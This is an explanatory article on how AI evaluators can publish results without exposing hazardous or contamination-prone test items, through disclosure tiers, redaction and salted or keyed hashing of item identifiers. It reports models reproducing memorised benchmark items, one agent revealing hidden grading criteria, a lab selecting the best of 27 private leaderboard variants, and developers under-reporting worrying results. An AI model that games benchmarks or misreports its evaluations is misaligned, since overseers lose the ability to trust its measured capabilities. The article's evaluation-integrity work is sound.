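# Publishing AI evaluation results without exposing dangerous test questions: hashed identifiers, aggregate scores and redaction

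## What evaluation data consist of and what they can give away

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to different models in the same way so they can compare the results. Some benchmarks cover school mathematics or programming, while others test whether a model has knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack.

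Evaluators have good reason to publish detailed results, because outsiders cannot check a bare percentage. But a detailed release can give dangerous material to people who would misuse it. It can also put test questions into the training data for later models, whose high scores may then show only that they remember the test. To limit these risks, evaluators may redact examples, report only totals, let approved outsiders check withheld material in private, or replace question identifiers with hashes, fixed-length strings that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original text.

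### The parts of one evaluation run

A toy benchmark called Quiz-6 has six harmless items. An item is one question or task, together with whatever an evaluator needs to pose and mark it.

| Identifier | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| quiz-001 | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |
| quiz-002 | How many sides does a hexagon have? | 6 |
| quiz-003 | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Mercury |
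| quiz-004 | Is a tomato, botanically, a fruit? | Yes |
| quiz-005 | In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 |
| quiz-006 | What is the longest river in Europe? | Volga |

The right-hand column is the answer key, which holds the correct answers or, for tasks with no single right answer, the marking rules. Bricman (2023) notes in *Hashmarks* that a real item may also include a passage of context and, in a multiple-choice test, several wrong options.

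An evaluator runs Quiz-6 on three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar. The evaluator puts each question in a prompt, the full text that the model receives. A prompt usually opens with an instruction such as "Answer briefly" and often includes a few solved examples to show the format. Those examples sometimes come from the same benchmark, so publishing one prompt can expose several items.

The model then writes a response, such as Ash's reply to quiz-004: "Yes. To a botanist, a fruit is the part of a plant that grows from the flower's ovary and holds the seeds." A person or a program compares the response with the key and enters 1 for right or 0 for wrong in the score table, which has one row per item and one column per model.

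| Item | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiz-001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| quiz-002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| quiz-003 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| quiz-004 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| quiz-005 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| quiz-006 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Aggregate score** | 83% | 67% | 50% |

An aggregate score is one number that summarises many items, here the percentage answered correctly. Everything above the bottom line is item-level data, as are the underlying prompts and responses.

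The metadata from a run also record who ran the test, on which version of the model, through which provider and with what settings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format with fields for all of this, plus an optional companion file for prompts, responses, reference answers and per-item scores. Settings can change a score substantially. Published scores for LLaMA 65B on the general-knowledge test MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8, and the gap came from differences in the software used to run the test.

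Evaluators routinely discard item-level data once they have the averages, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper from Johns Hopkins University and five other institutions. In one example, the researchers took 1,000 items from a test of simple deduction, in which a model must work out which animal another animal fears, and grouped the items by how models performed on them. The groups largely followed the correct answer: one consisted entirely of "sheep" items and another almost entirely of "wolf" items. Scores therefore depended partly on which animal a model tends to name, a flaw that average scores could not have revealed.

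### What each part gives away

The usual term for this danger is "information hazard", which Bostrom's philosophy paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) still starts from that definition. The information can be specific data, such as a blueprint, or a general idea without details.

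Pointing to a potent idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already public, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm must search through countless options, and publicity about the most worrying ones shortens the search. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them".

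Question text carries this kind of risk even without answers. The questions in Quiz-6 show only that their author likes geography, but those in a benchmark of dangerous knowledge would show what specialists think is worth knowing. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous. Benchmark authors look for hard questions, so a good test of dangerous knowledge will tend to point to those pieces.

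The answer key gives away the knowledge itself. Bricman compares questions published with their correct answers to a public "FAQ" on the dangerous subject.

Responses are easier to overlook, and they can reveal more than the answer key. The key to quiz-004 is one word, but Ash's response adds a definition. On a harder task, a successful response may be a complete set of instructions, and a response that scored 0 may still get most of the steps right. The number of responses also makes them hard to review. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies the position paper on item-level data, holds more than 10.7 million responses to about 160,000 items, or roughly 67 per item. A reviewer who had cleared every question and answer for release would still have nearly all of the text left to read.

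Scores contain no dangerous knowledge, but they show which model to ask for it. The Quiz-6 table shows that Birch is the best model to ask about European rivers. A similar table for hazardous questions would identify the model that answers the most correctly and refuses the fewest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, advises against drawing undue attention to models that are good at producing harmful information and have weak safeguards. It still favours naming the tested models in most cases, including models already available to the public, because outside experts can then help fix the problem.

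Metadata can also reveal information about the questions. A topic label on a row shows part of what the question was about, and anyone with a copy of the benchmark can use an ordinary identifier such as quiz-005 to look up the question's text.

Withholding information also carries risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to its value. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013 in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and, as a precaution, kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. That decision limited who could work on a treatment and made it harder to correct what turned out to be a mistaken alarm. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings on both how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked.

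### Misuse and contamination

Evaluators also withhold harmless items to prevent contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. If Cedar's developer trained it on a web page listing Quiz-6 with its answer key, Cedar might score 100% and be no better at any other quiz. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) lists two other ways test material can reach a model. The model may look it up during the test, or the testing software may pass it along by mistake. Either can make a score unreliable even when the training data contain no test items.

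*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) examined contamination in four public base models, which have had general training on text but not the later tuning that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

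ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval, including a typing error in one of the originals. It also reproduced 85.4% of the items in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of the HumanEval items and none of the OpenBookQA items.

To see how much of the scores came from leaked items, the researchers marked every leaked item wrong and recomputed the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

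The adjusted score is deliberately strict. If Ash had memorised quiz-002 and quiz-003, the method would cut its result from five right to three, although Ash might well have answered both correctly without memorising them. The method also flags some matches that don't come from memorisation. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other, and the method flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark as leaked for all four models. Those matches account for about a third of DeepSeek's small loss and very little of ERNIE's large one. A result of zero does not prove that the training data were clean, since a model may have been trained on an item and not recite it. The test also cannot show whether a developer included the items on purpose.

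Marking rules can leak, as can questions. Qin and colleagues also repeated an earlier test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer. One task asked for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers had the model list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden marking program checks.

Misuse and contamination can both justify withholding the same file, but they call for different measures, partly because the two risks change differently over time. The position paper on item-level data suggests releasing items after a fixed embargo. This suits contamination well, because a leak does little harm once a benchmark is retired, and new items can replace the old ones. But a dangerous answer stays dangerous after the test is obsolete, and Lewis and colleagues point out that it can become more dangerous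 when the techniques needed to use it get cheaper.

Redacting one sensitive name may make an example question safe to print, but a model can still memorise most of its wording.

Concerns about misuse and contamination conflict most over what to tell the model's developer. To reduce misuse, an evaluator should often tell the developer about a weakness, and the Frontier Model Forum wants specific weaknesses reported privately to those who can fix them. But the developer should not see the test items, because of the risk of contamination. An evaluator with a hazardous benchmark faces both concerns and may need to report a weakness without sharing the questions that revealed it.

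The position paper answers the contamination objection by arguing that openness also helps, because developers can filter known test items out of their training data. This depends on developers wanting to filter, and one who would prefer a higher score may leave the items in.

### Who might read a release

Most readers of a published evaluation are members of the public who mean no harm. They can still cause it by posting interesting questions on sites where developers later collect training data, or by making a dangerous idea better known. A notice at the top of the file asking readers not to spread its contents will not reach everyone who sees a copy.

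Malicious actors differ widely in skill, and Lewis and colleagues argue that this should affect what gets published. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, withholding something easy to discover achieves little, since they probably know it or will soon find it. If they are many and unskilled, most of them may be unable to discover it alone. An evaluator who asks only whether an answer is already on the internet overlooks this second group. Capable models complicate the distinction, because a novice can use published scores to choose which model to ask for help.

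A developer trying to raise a model's score wants the test items or anything close to them, and may not need a publication to get them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's own online interface shows that developer every prompt in plain text. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to honour them. Some developers work hard for a ranking. *Double Blind Evals* cites a finding that one leading laboratory tried 27 private variants of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best. Leakage does the evaluator the same damage when it is accidental, and the paper cites separate work that found strong evidence of it in roughly half of 31 models.

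Insiders already hold some of the items. They may have written questions, marked responses or paid for the work. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is one example. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set kept back from it. In April 2026 Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still carried a notice that OpenAI had exclusive access to a subset of the problems. This access is not evidence of cheating, and the holdout set provides a check, because a model that did much better on the problems its developer could see than on the holdout set would arouse suspicion.

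Disguising the data is also least effective against insiders. Someone who knows a few of the real questions, and how particular models answered them, can look for the matching rows in a table with scrambled identifiers, even though the table may mean nothing to an outsider.

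## Deciding which parts of an evaluation may be published

Someone has to decide who may see each part of an evaluation before the evaluator hashes identifiers or removes words. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes openness the default, except for datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test sets that could end up in training data. The institute would also give more detail to trusted bodies such as governments, and still more to developers who have to fix a weakness.

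The Frontier Model Forum drew up a similar division in March 2025 for evaluations of biological knowledge and skill. Under its three tiers, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. When a detail's risk is uncertain, the default is therefore to withhold it, whereas the Canadian default is to publish it. The tiers came from expert discussions and reflect the preliminary thinking of the Forum's members.

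### The three tiers

| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs there | What belongs there unless the result is worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific domain, general methods, full methods and results for public benchmarks, profile of human participants, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, go-between organisations | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of results, model enhancements |
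| Private | The model's developer and others who must act on the information, such as a security agency | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model, which may reach more people once fixed |

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what help the AI might give them. Model enhancements are techniques for increasing what a model can do, such as connecting it to tools or training it further on one subject.

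Even for a private test, the Forum wants the public tier of the report to include the model's accuracy, an overall risk level with and without safeguards, and one example question with the hazardous parts removed. If the benchmark is already public, the evaluator should report the methods and results in full.

The Forum's list covers only some of what a run like Quiz-6 produces. The questions and answer key form a private dataset, so they belong in the private tier, and the aggregate scores count as public findings. The list has no entry for the models' responses or for a score table with one row per item. Responses that contain hazardous knowledge presumably belong with the dataset. The score table is harder to place because it contains no dangerous text but reveals much more than a high-level finding.

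Footnotes to the tiers record where experts disagreed. Many wanted evaluators to publish model enhancements, but the Forum kept these in the trusted-network tier for lack of consensus. Readers need to know how much effort went into raising a score, because a poor score means little if nobody tried hard to get a good one. But describing what raised the score also shows malicious users how to raise it. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that a public report could give the number of hours spent, or a general principle such as tool use, without the details.

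Other footnotes allow more or less disclosure for particular entries. In some cases, evaluators may share private datasets with trusted networks to help one another assess models. If the results are concerning, they may also keep the biological sub-domain private or describe the human participants only in general terms.

### When a model passes the test

Suppose that European rivers were a dangerous subject, and that quiz-006, which asks for the longest river in Europe, came from a private test on that subject. The evaluator first runs the question on the models Ash and Cedar, and both get it wrong.

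Under the Forum's tiers, the public report can name both models, give the subject as geography and state that the test uses short answers. It can include a redacted example, such as "What is the longest [feature] in [continent]?", and report that neither model answered correctly. The exact question and its answer stay private.

Some experts think the evaluator should publish even more at this point. The result supports an inability claim, which is a claim that a model lacks a certain capability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and the details are less dangerous if it is true.

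Then the evaluator tests Birch, which answers "Volga". This makes the redacted example more dangerous, even though the question is the same, because a reader who fills in the blanks now has a prompt that works on a model named in the report.

The finding that Birch gives this answer to this wording therefore goes to the private tier, here Birch's developer and perhaps a government agency. Trusted networks may learn that one model gave the answer, but not the model's name or the prompt. The public may learn only the overall risk level. The evaluator can tell more people once the developer has fixed the problem or after a set period, which the Forum suggests should be 12 months.

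If Birch is already on sale, the Forum's preference for naming publicly available models conflicts with its advice not to reveal that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. The Forum does not explain which should take priority. Waiting for a fix also makes little sense if people can download Birch and run their own copies, because the developer cannot repair those copies.

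Publication rules that depend on the result can also reveal it. If an evaluator publishes example items whenever models fail and stops when one passes, regular readers will notice the gap and guess the reason. The evaluator can avoid this by deciding before the test which fields to publish, and then leaving out the same ones whatever the result. Readers then get less detail about the failures, though some of the Forum's experts want more.

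### Judging how hazardous a detail is

The tiers assume that an evaluator can recognise a hazardous detail. Almost any information could help someone do harm, so RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* singles out the "information hazard of concern". This is information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

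RAND designed the framework for its own biosecurity research, but an AI evaluator could follow the same steps. The project leader fills in a short form to accompany the proposal, stating whether the project is likely to discover, create or amplify an information hazard. If the answer is no, the leader can skip the follow-up questions on the hazard. The leader also describes the good the information could do, including benefits that would be lost if the team withheld it.

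The team fills in a longer form within eight weeks of the start, when it knows more about what it may find. It repeats both forms before publication to catch hazards that nobody expected. This last round matters most for an evaluator, because a model like Birch may pass a test that every earlier model failed.

On the longer form, the team scores the likelihood of misuse and its consequences from 1 to 5. The scores place the project on a five-by-five grid, which leads to one of four recommendations:

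- Proceed without restrictions.
- Publish the results, but leave out hazardous parts such as the method or sensitive datasets.
- Share the results only with selected people who need to know them.
- Do not do the research, which for a benchmark would mean never writing the questions.

In RAND's worked example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 lead to publication without the method or the sensitive data.

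The grid is crude for rare disasters because it gives a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance the same likelihood score, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. RAND's researchers therefore recommend particular care with unlikely but severe events, including calculating expected harm directly. They also report a warning from one of their experts, which applies to any scheme with a trusted tier, that it is very hard to control where information goes after a government has received it, even on a need-to-know basis.

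SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, withholds two kinds of material under its 2026 principles for model assessment. The first is material in the refusal set of BioTIER, a benchmark its researchers built. The second is material considered hazardous by people it consults in universities, civil society and government. It can withhold material by redacting it, anonymising it or restricting who may see it.

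*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes three sets of prompts, 542 in total, that test whether models refuse dangerous biological questions and still answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and every prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | No ordinary user; only specially vetted people who test safeguards |
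| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The top two sets make up the refusal set, which has 398 prompts. Related Biology is also useful to an evaluator because 10 of its 24 themes are deliberately close to the boundary and show which material sounds alarming but is safe to discuss.

A refusal benchmark can help decide what to publish, because a public report should not give readers an answer that a model ought to refuse them. Someone still has to judge whether the methods, examples or results in a report would answer one of the 398 prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that only AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request access, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. Marshall and colleagues also expect to revise the sets as new risks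 appear, so consultation has to cover whatever the current version misses.

The BioTIER paper shows how a result can make a detail sensitive. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and published each one's name and refusal rate, including the least cautious, which refused only 5.6% of the prompts it should have refused. Most models answered every prompt in one theme. Even among the four most cautious models, that theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered. The paper calls the theme only "CA-1" for safety, so readers can see that nearly all models share a weakness without learning what it is.

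The researchers disclosed more about models than about topics. This helps developers and regulators compare safeguards, but it also helps malicious readers choose a model. The refusal rates measure whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct, so they may overstate how useful a permissive model would be.

### Who may remove a finding

Readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether it hides a dangerous method or an embarrassing result. SecureBio therefore lets developers review each report before publication to identify confidential business information, but they may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions, so readers know whether the visible evidence is enough to support those conclusions.

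These principles build on *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, of which SecureBio is a member. According to SecureBio, the standard covers access to models, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information.

Editorial control becomes more important when evaluators work inside the companies they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on frontier AI companies to bring in independent evaluators who have full editorial control and are open about their methods, their findings and the access they had.

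Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with the influence of future access, since an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the developer. This is a serious limit on any ban on developers' redactions, because the ban protects findings already in the report but cannot restore those the evaluator chose to leave out.

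### What readers need in order to judge a result

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) approaches the decision by considering what readers need. It sets a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests in model reports, the documents that developers publish about new models. The researchers refined its 28 criteria with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Two of the researchers calling for more detail work at SecureBio, which also withholds such detail.

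Most of STREAM's criteria cover information that would be of little use to an attacker, such as the number of items, the answer format, how the evaluator marked the answers, the exact model version, the uncertainty in the score and the performance of human experts. STREAM also calls for a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without that, a reader cannot tell whether the test could have counted against the model.

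The criterion that asks for an example item and answer is the most likely to cause trouble. Developers may redact major parts of the example if readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, they must also state whether the example is typical of the test.

STREAM also lets a developer give details that are too sensitive to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The developer then loses no credit for leaving the details out. Readers still have to trust an account of what the details show, but it comes from the independent body rather than the company releasing the model. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, as warnings about safety claims that outsiders could not check.

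Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met each of 16 criteria fully or in part, but none met the other seven of the 23. None of the reports included an example item.

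That omission matters most for private tests, because readers cannot find the questions elsewhere. The Claude Opus 4 report gave results for a private 33-question test of biological weapons knowledge. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan, or whether a broad summary would earn the same mark as a precise technical answer. One redacted example would have clarified much of this and exposed only one of the 33 questions to contamination.

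Other omissions are harder to explain as safety precautions. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect for one test because the experts had faced a harder format. The expert scores were already public, and leaving them out made it harder to see how capable the model was.

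The o3 report shows how much even a test's format can affect the results. In it, both o3 and the earlier model o1 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct option. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that required finding all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, but a reader of the o3 report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

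All three reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed of their time. The researchers had the impression that reports had become more detailed over the years, so their comparison is better evidence of which details developers tend to leave out than of how any company reports today.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reached a similar conclusion for Epoch AI after looking at eight AI companies. One of their examples is Anthropic's trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people with a task about acquiring biological weapons. People who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. Anthropic's report did not give the highest possible score, so readers could not tell what reaching the threshold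 would mean.

Ho and Berg accept that Anthropic may have had good reason to keep the marking rules private. But the range of possible scores could be published, since an attacker would learn nothing from it. They found they could do little more than trust the companies' results, and they point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work.

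Their examples show that hazards cannot explain every gap, but not that the companies meant to hide anything. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often write these reports on tight commercial schedules, and a hurried team can easily forget to state the maximum score. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can ask what a malicious reader would gain from each missing detail, and if the answer is nothing, the hazard does not justify leaving it out.

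### What the law lets developers remove

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents. It allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

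This duty to explain resembles SecureBio's rule, but SB 53 does not require the developer to state whether the missing material affects the document's conclusions. It also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, so a developer may be able to withhold a commercially valuable private test even if its questions are harmless.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the large-scale risks that the most capable models may pose. They may remove material that would weaken their safety or security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a model report must still describe the risk assessment results at a high level. The European Commission's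 AI Office receives the fuller report, so it can compare that report with the published summary.

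## Replacing question identifiers with salted hashes

An evaluator publishing a score table with one row per item can replace row labels such as quiz-006 with codes, so that people with a copy of the benchmark cannot simply look up the questions. Hashing the labels is one way to make the codes. How well the codes hide the labels depends mostly on whether the evaluator includes a secret value in the hash input.

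### Hashes, salts and keys

A hash function takes a text of any length and produces a string of fixed length, called the digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters from 0–9 and a–f. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the digest to the input, but anyone who guesses the input can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the digests.

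A salt is extra data that the evaluator adds to the input before hashing. With the salt "maple", the input "1" becomes "maple1", which has a different digest. A salt can be public or secret. If it is public, readers can't look up the digest in a list compiled before the salt existed, but they can add the salt to their own guesses and hash them.

A keyed hash needs a secret key as well as the input. The standard version, HMAC, runs an ordinary hash function twice and mixes in the key each time:

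HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function, K the key (padded to a set length) and m the input. The symbol ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ combines the key bit by bit with one of two fixed public constants, opad and ipad.

In *Pseudonymisation and hashing ID values*, a guide for researchers who share questionnaire data, Evans (2025) applies a keyed hash to the serial numbers 1, 2 and 3 with each of two keys. The table shows the first eight characters of each digest, next to those of the unkeyed SHA-256 digests.

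| Serial number | No key | Evans's first key | Evans's second key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273 | 52bd7c72 | ceb71995 |
| 2 | d4735e3a | ee4e5794 | 0764f912 |
| 3 | 4e074085 | 2c92e1df | 8aecb61f |

All three columns look equally random, but anyone who hashes "1" with SHA-256 gets a hash starting with 6b86b273, while the values in the other two columns depend on the key.

### From question to code

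1. **Choose the input.** A serial number stays the same when someone corrects a typing error, so the item keeps its code. Question text gives the same code to copies of a question in different benchmarks, but moving one comma changes it. Using both gives each version of each item its own code.
2. **Normalise it.** "quiz-001", "001" and "1" have unrelated digests, so the evaluator needs a fixed rule, such as dropping the prefix and the leading zeros. For question text, the rule might remove stray spaces and settle on one way of encoding accented letters. Converting everything to lower case is riskier, because two programming questions may differ only in their capitals.
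3. **Add the salt or key.** It also helps to put the benchmark's name in front of the input, so that item 1 of another benchmark gets a different code under the same key.
4. **Hash the result.**
5. **Shorten the digest.** Each character carries 4 bits, so the first eight characters carry 32 bits and the first sixteen carry 64.
6. **Check for collisions.** A collision occurs when two items get the same code.
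7. **Publish the codes with the scores, sorted by code.** If the rows stay in their original order, the first one is still obviously quiz-001.

For Quiz-6, the evaluator hashes "Quiz-6|1" to "Quiz-6|6" with a secret key and keeps eight characters of each digest. These codes are invented for illustration:

| Code | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2f8a6d13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 48ce15af | 0 | 1 | 0 |
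| 71d3fa48 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9c41e07b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b6290ce5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e05b7c92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The evaluator can tell that 48ce15af is the question about Europe's longest river. An outsider can tell only that Birch alone got it right.

Collisions are very unlikely among six items but more likely in larger benchmarks. The chance of at least one collision is roughly the number of pairs of items divided by the number of possible codes. With 10,000 items there are 49,995,000 pairs, and 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion codes, so the chance is about 1.2%. An archive the size of OpenEval, with about 160,000 items, would average about three colliding pairs with 32-bit codes. With 64-bit codes, the chance for 10,000 items falls to about 1 in 370 billion.

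If two questions share a code, called a collision, anyone combining tables would treat them as one question. The evaluator can check for collisions before publication and lengthen all the codes if there are any. Changing the codes is harder once people use them, so a benchmark that will grow should start with 64-bit codes.

### What readers can do with the codes

The codes let readers match results for the same item without seeing the question. The averages show only that Ash scored 83% and Birch 67%. The coded table also shows that Ash alone was right on two items and Birch alone on one, too small a difference to conclude that Ash is better. McNemar's test, a common statistical check for such comparisons, uses these two counts.

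*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) compares 12 models on medical physics calculations. Nusrat released item-level outcomes for every model under hashed identifiers, but not the test items or the models' responses. To save money, Nusrat ran two of the models on only half the items, so anyone comparing GPT-6 Astra's 100.0% with GPT-6.1 Sol's 99.7% needs to know which items both models answered. The hashed identifiers can show this.

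Codes also let evaluators correct results. If the answer to quiz-004 is disputed, the evaluator can announce that 71d3fa48 is unreliable, and readers can drop that row from their analyses. If the code was computed from the question text, rewording quiz-004 would give it a new code and separate it from its old results. A code computed from the serial number would stay the same after rewording, even though models had answered different versions of the question. Adding a column for the benchmark version avoids this confusion.

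Salted hashes can also link other kinds of data. In *Insights on Student Learning from Live Classroom Polls*, Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026) hashed students' identities with a local salt and used the codes to connect their poll responses to a survey. The researchers could follow one student through 47 sessions without naming anyone in the results.

### Undoing a hash by guessing

The best-known failure of hashed identifiers involved personal data. In 2014, a freedom of information request made public the records of more than 173 million New York taxi trips. The city's taxi commission had replaced each driver's licence number and each taxi's medallion number with an unsalted digest from MD5, an older hash function.

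Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, looked at one driver who seemed to have an implausible amount of business. The driver's code was the MD5 hash of the character 0. The row was a data error, but it showed that the codes were MD5 hashes. There were only about 3 million possible licence numbers and 19 million possible medallion numbers, and Pandurangan hashed all 22 million in under two minutes. He then replaced every code in the file with the original number in less than an hour, using about ten computers. Other public records linked the licence numbers to drivers' names.

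A newer hash function would not have prevented this guess-and-check attack, because the attacker only needs a list of possible inputs short enough to try and never has to run the function backwards.

A benchmark has few serial numbers, so an attacker can quickly hash them all. Pandurangan's computer managed about 180,000 hashes a second, so it would have hashed 10,000 serial numbers in about a twentieth of a second. If the evaluator publishes the salt, the attacker adds it to each guess and needs no more time. If each item has its own public salt, the attacker has to hash every serial number again for each item. For 10,000 items that means 100 million hashes, or about nine minutes at the same speed.

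Hashing the question text is safer only if the text is hard to guess. The template "What is the capital of [country]?" has about 200 possible versions, and 50 templates of that size produce 10,000 candidates. A long question about an unusual situation is much harder to guess, but someone who has a copy does not need to guess it. If the evaluator publishes plain hashes of the question text, a developer that logged the prompts from a test of its model can hash the questions in them and find the matching rows.

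Reversing a hashed serial number usually reveals less than correctly guessing hashed question text, which confirms the question itself. An outsider who recovers "quiz-006" doesn't learn that the item is about rivers, unless the numbers follow a known order of topics.

Shortening the digest does not prevent guessing either. A wrong guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching a particular 32-bit code, so a match is still strong evidence that the guess is right. Codes short enough to leave real doubt would be useless for joining tables. With 8 bits, for example, 10,000 items would have to share 256 codes.

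Schneier on Security's *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function* (2014) attributed the taxi failure to the missing salt, a long random string that the city should have added to each number. A reader replied that with so few possible numbers, even a salt would only have slowed the attack. The reader would be right if the city had published the salt with the data, but a long random salt kept secret would have protected the numbers.

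If the hashes use a secret 128-bit key, an attacker who has all 10,000 candidate serial numbers can't compute their hashes without that key. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

This holds only for keys chosen at random. Evans's second key, "newKey", is fine for a demonstration but would be a poor choice for real data. An attacker could try all of the roughly 20 billion strings of six upper- and lower-case letters in days, even at 2014 speeds. The attacker could recognise the right key without inside help, because hashing the known serial numbers with it reproduces the published codes.

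US regulators have warned for years against treating hashed data as anonymous, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) repeated the warning in July 2024 in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*. Its former chief technologist, Ed Felten, wrote in 2012 that guess-and-check could reverse the hash of a US Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. The FTC now puts the time at a few seconds.

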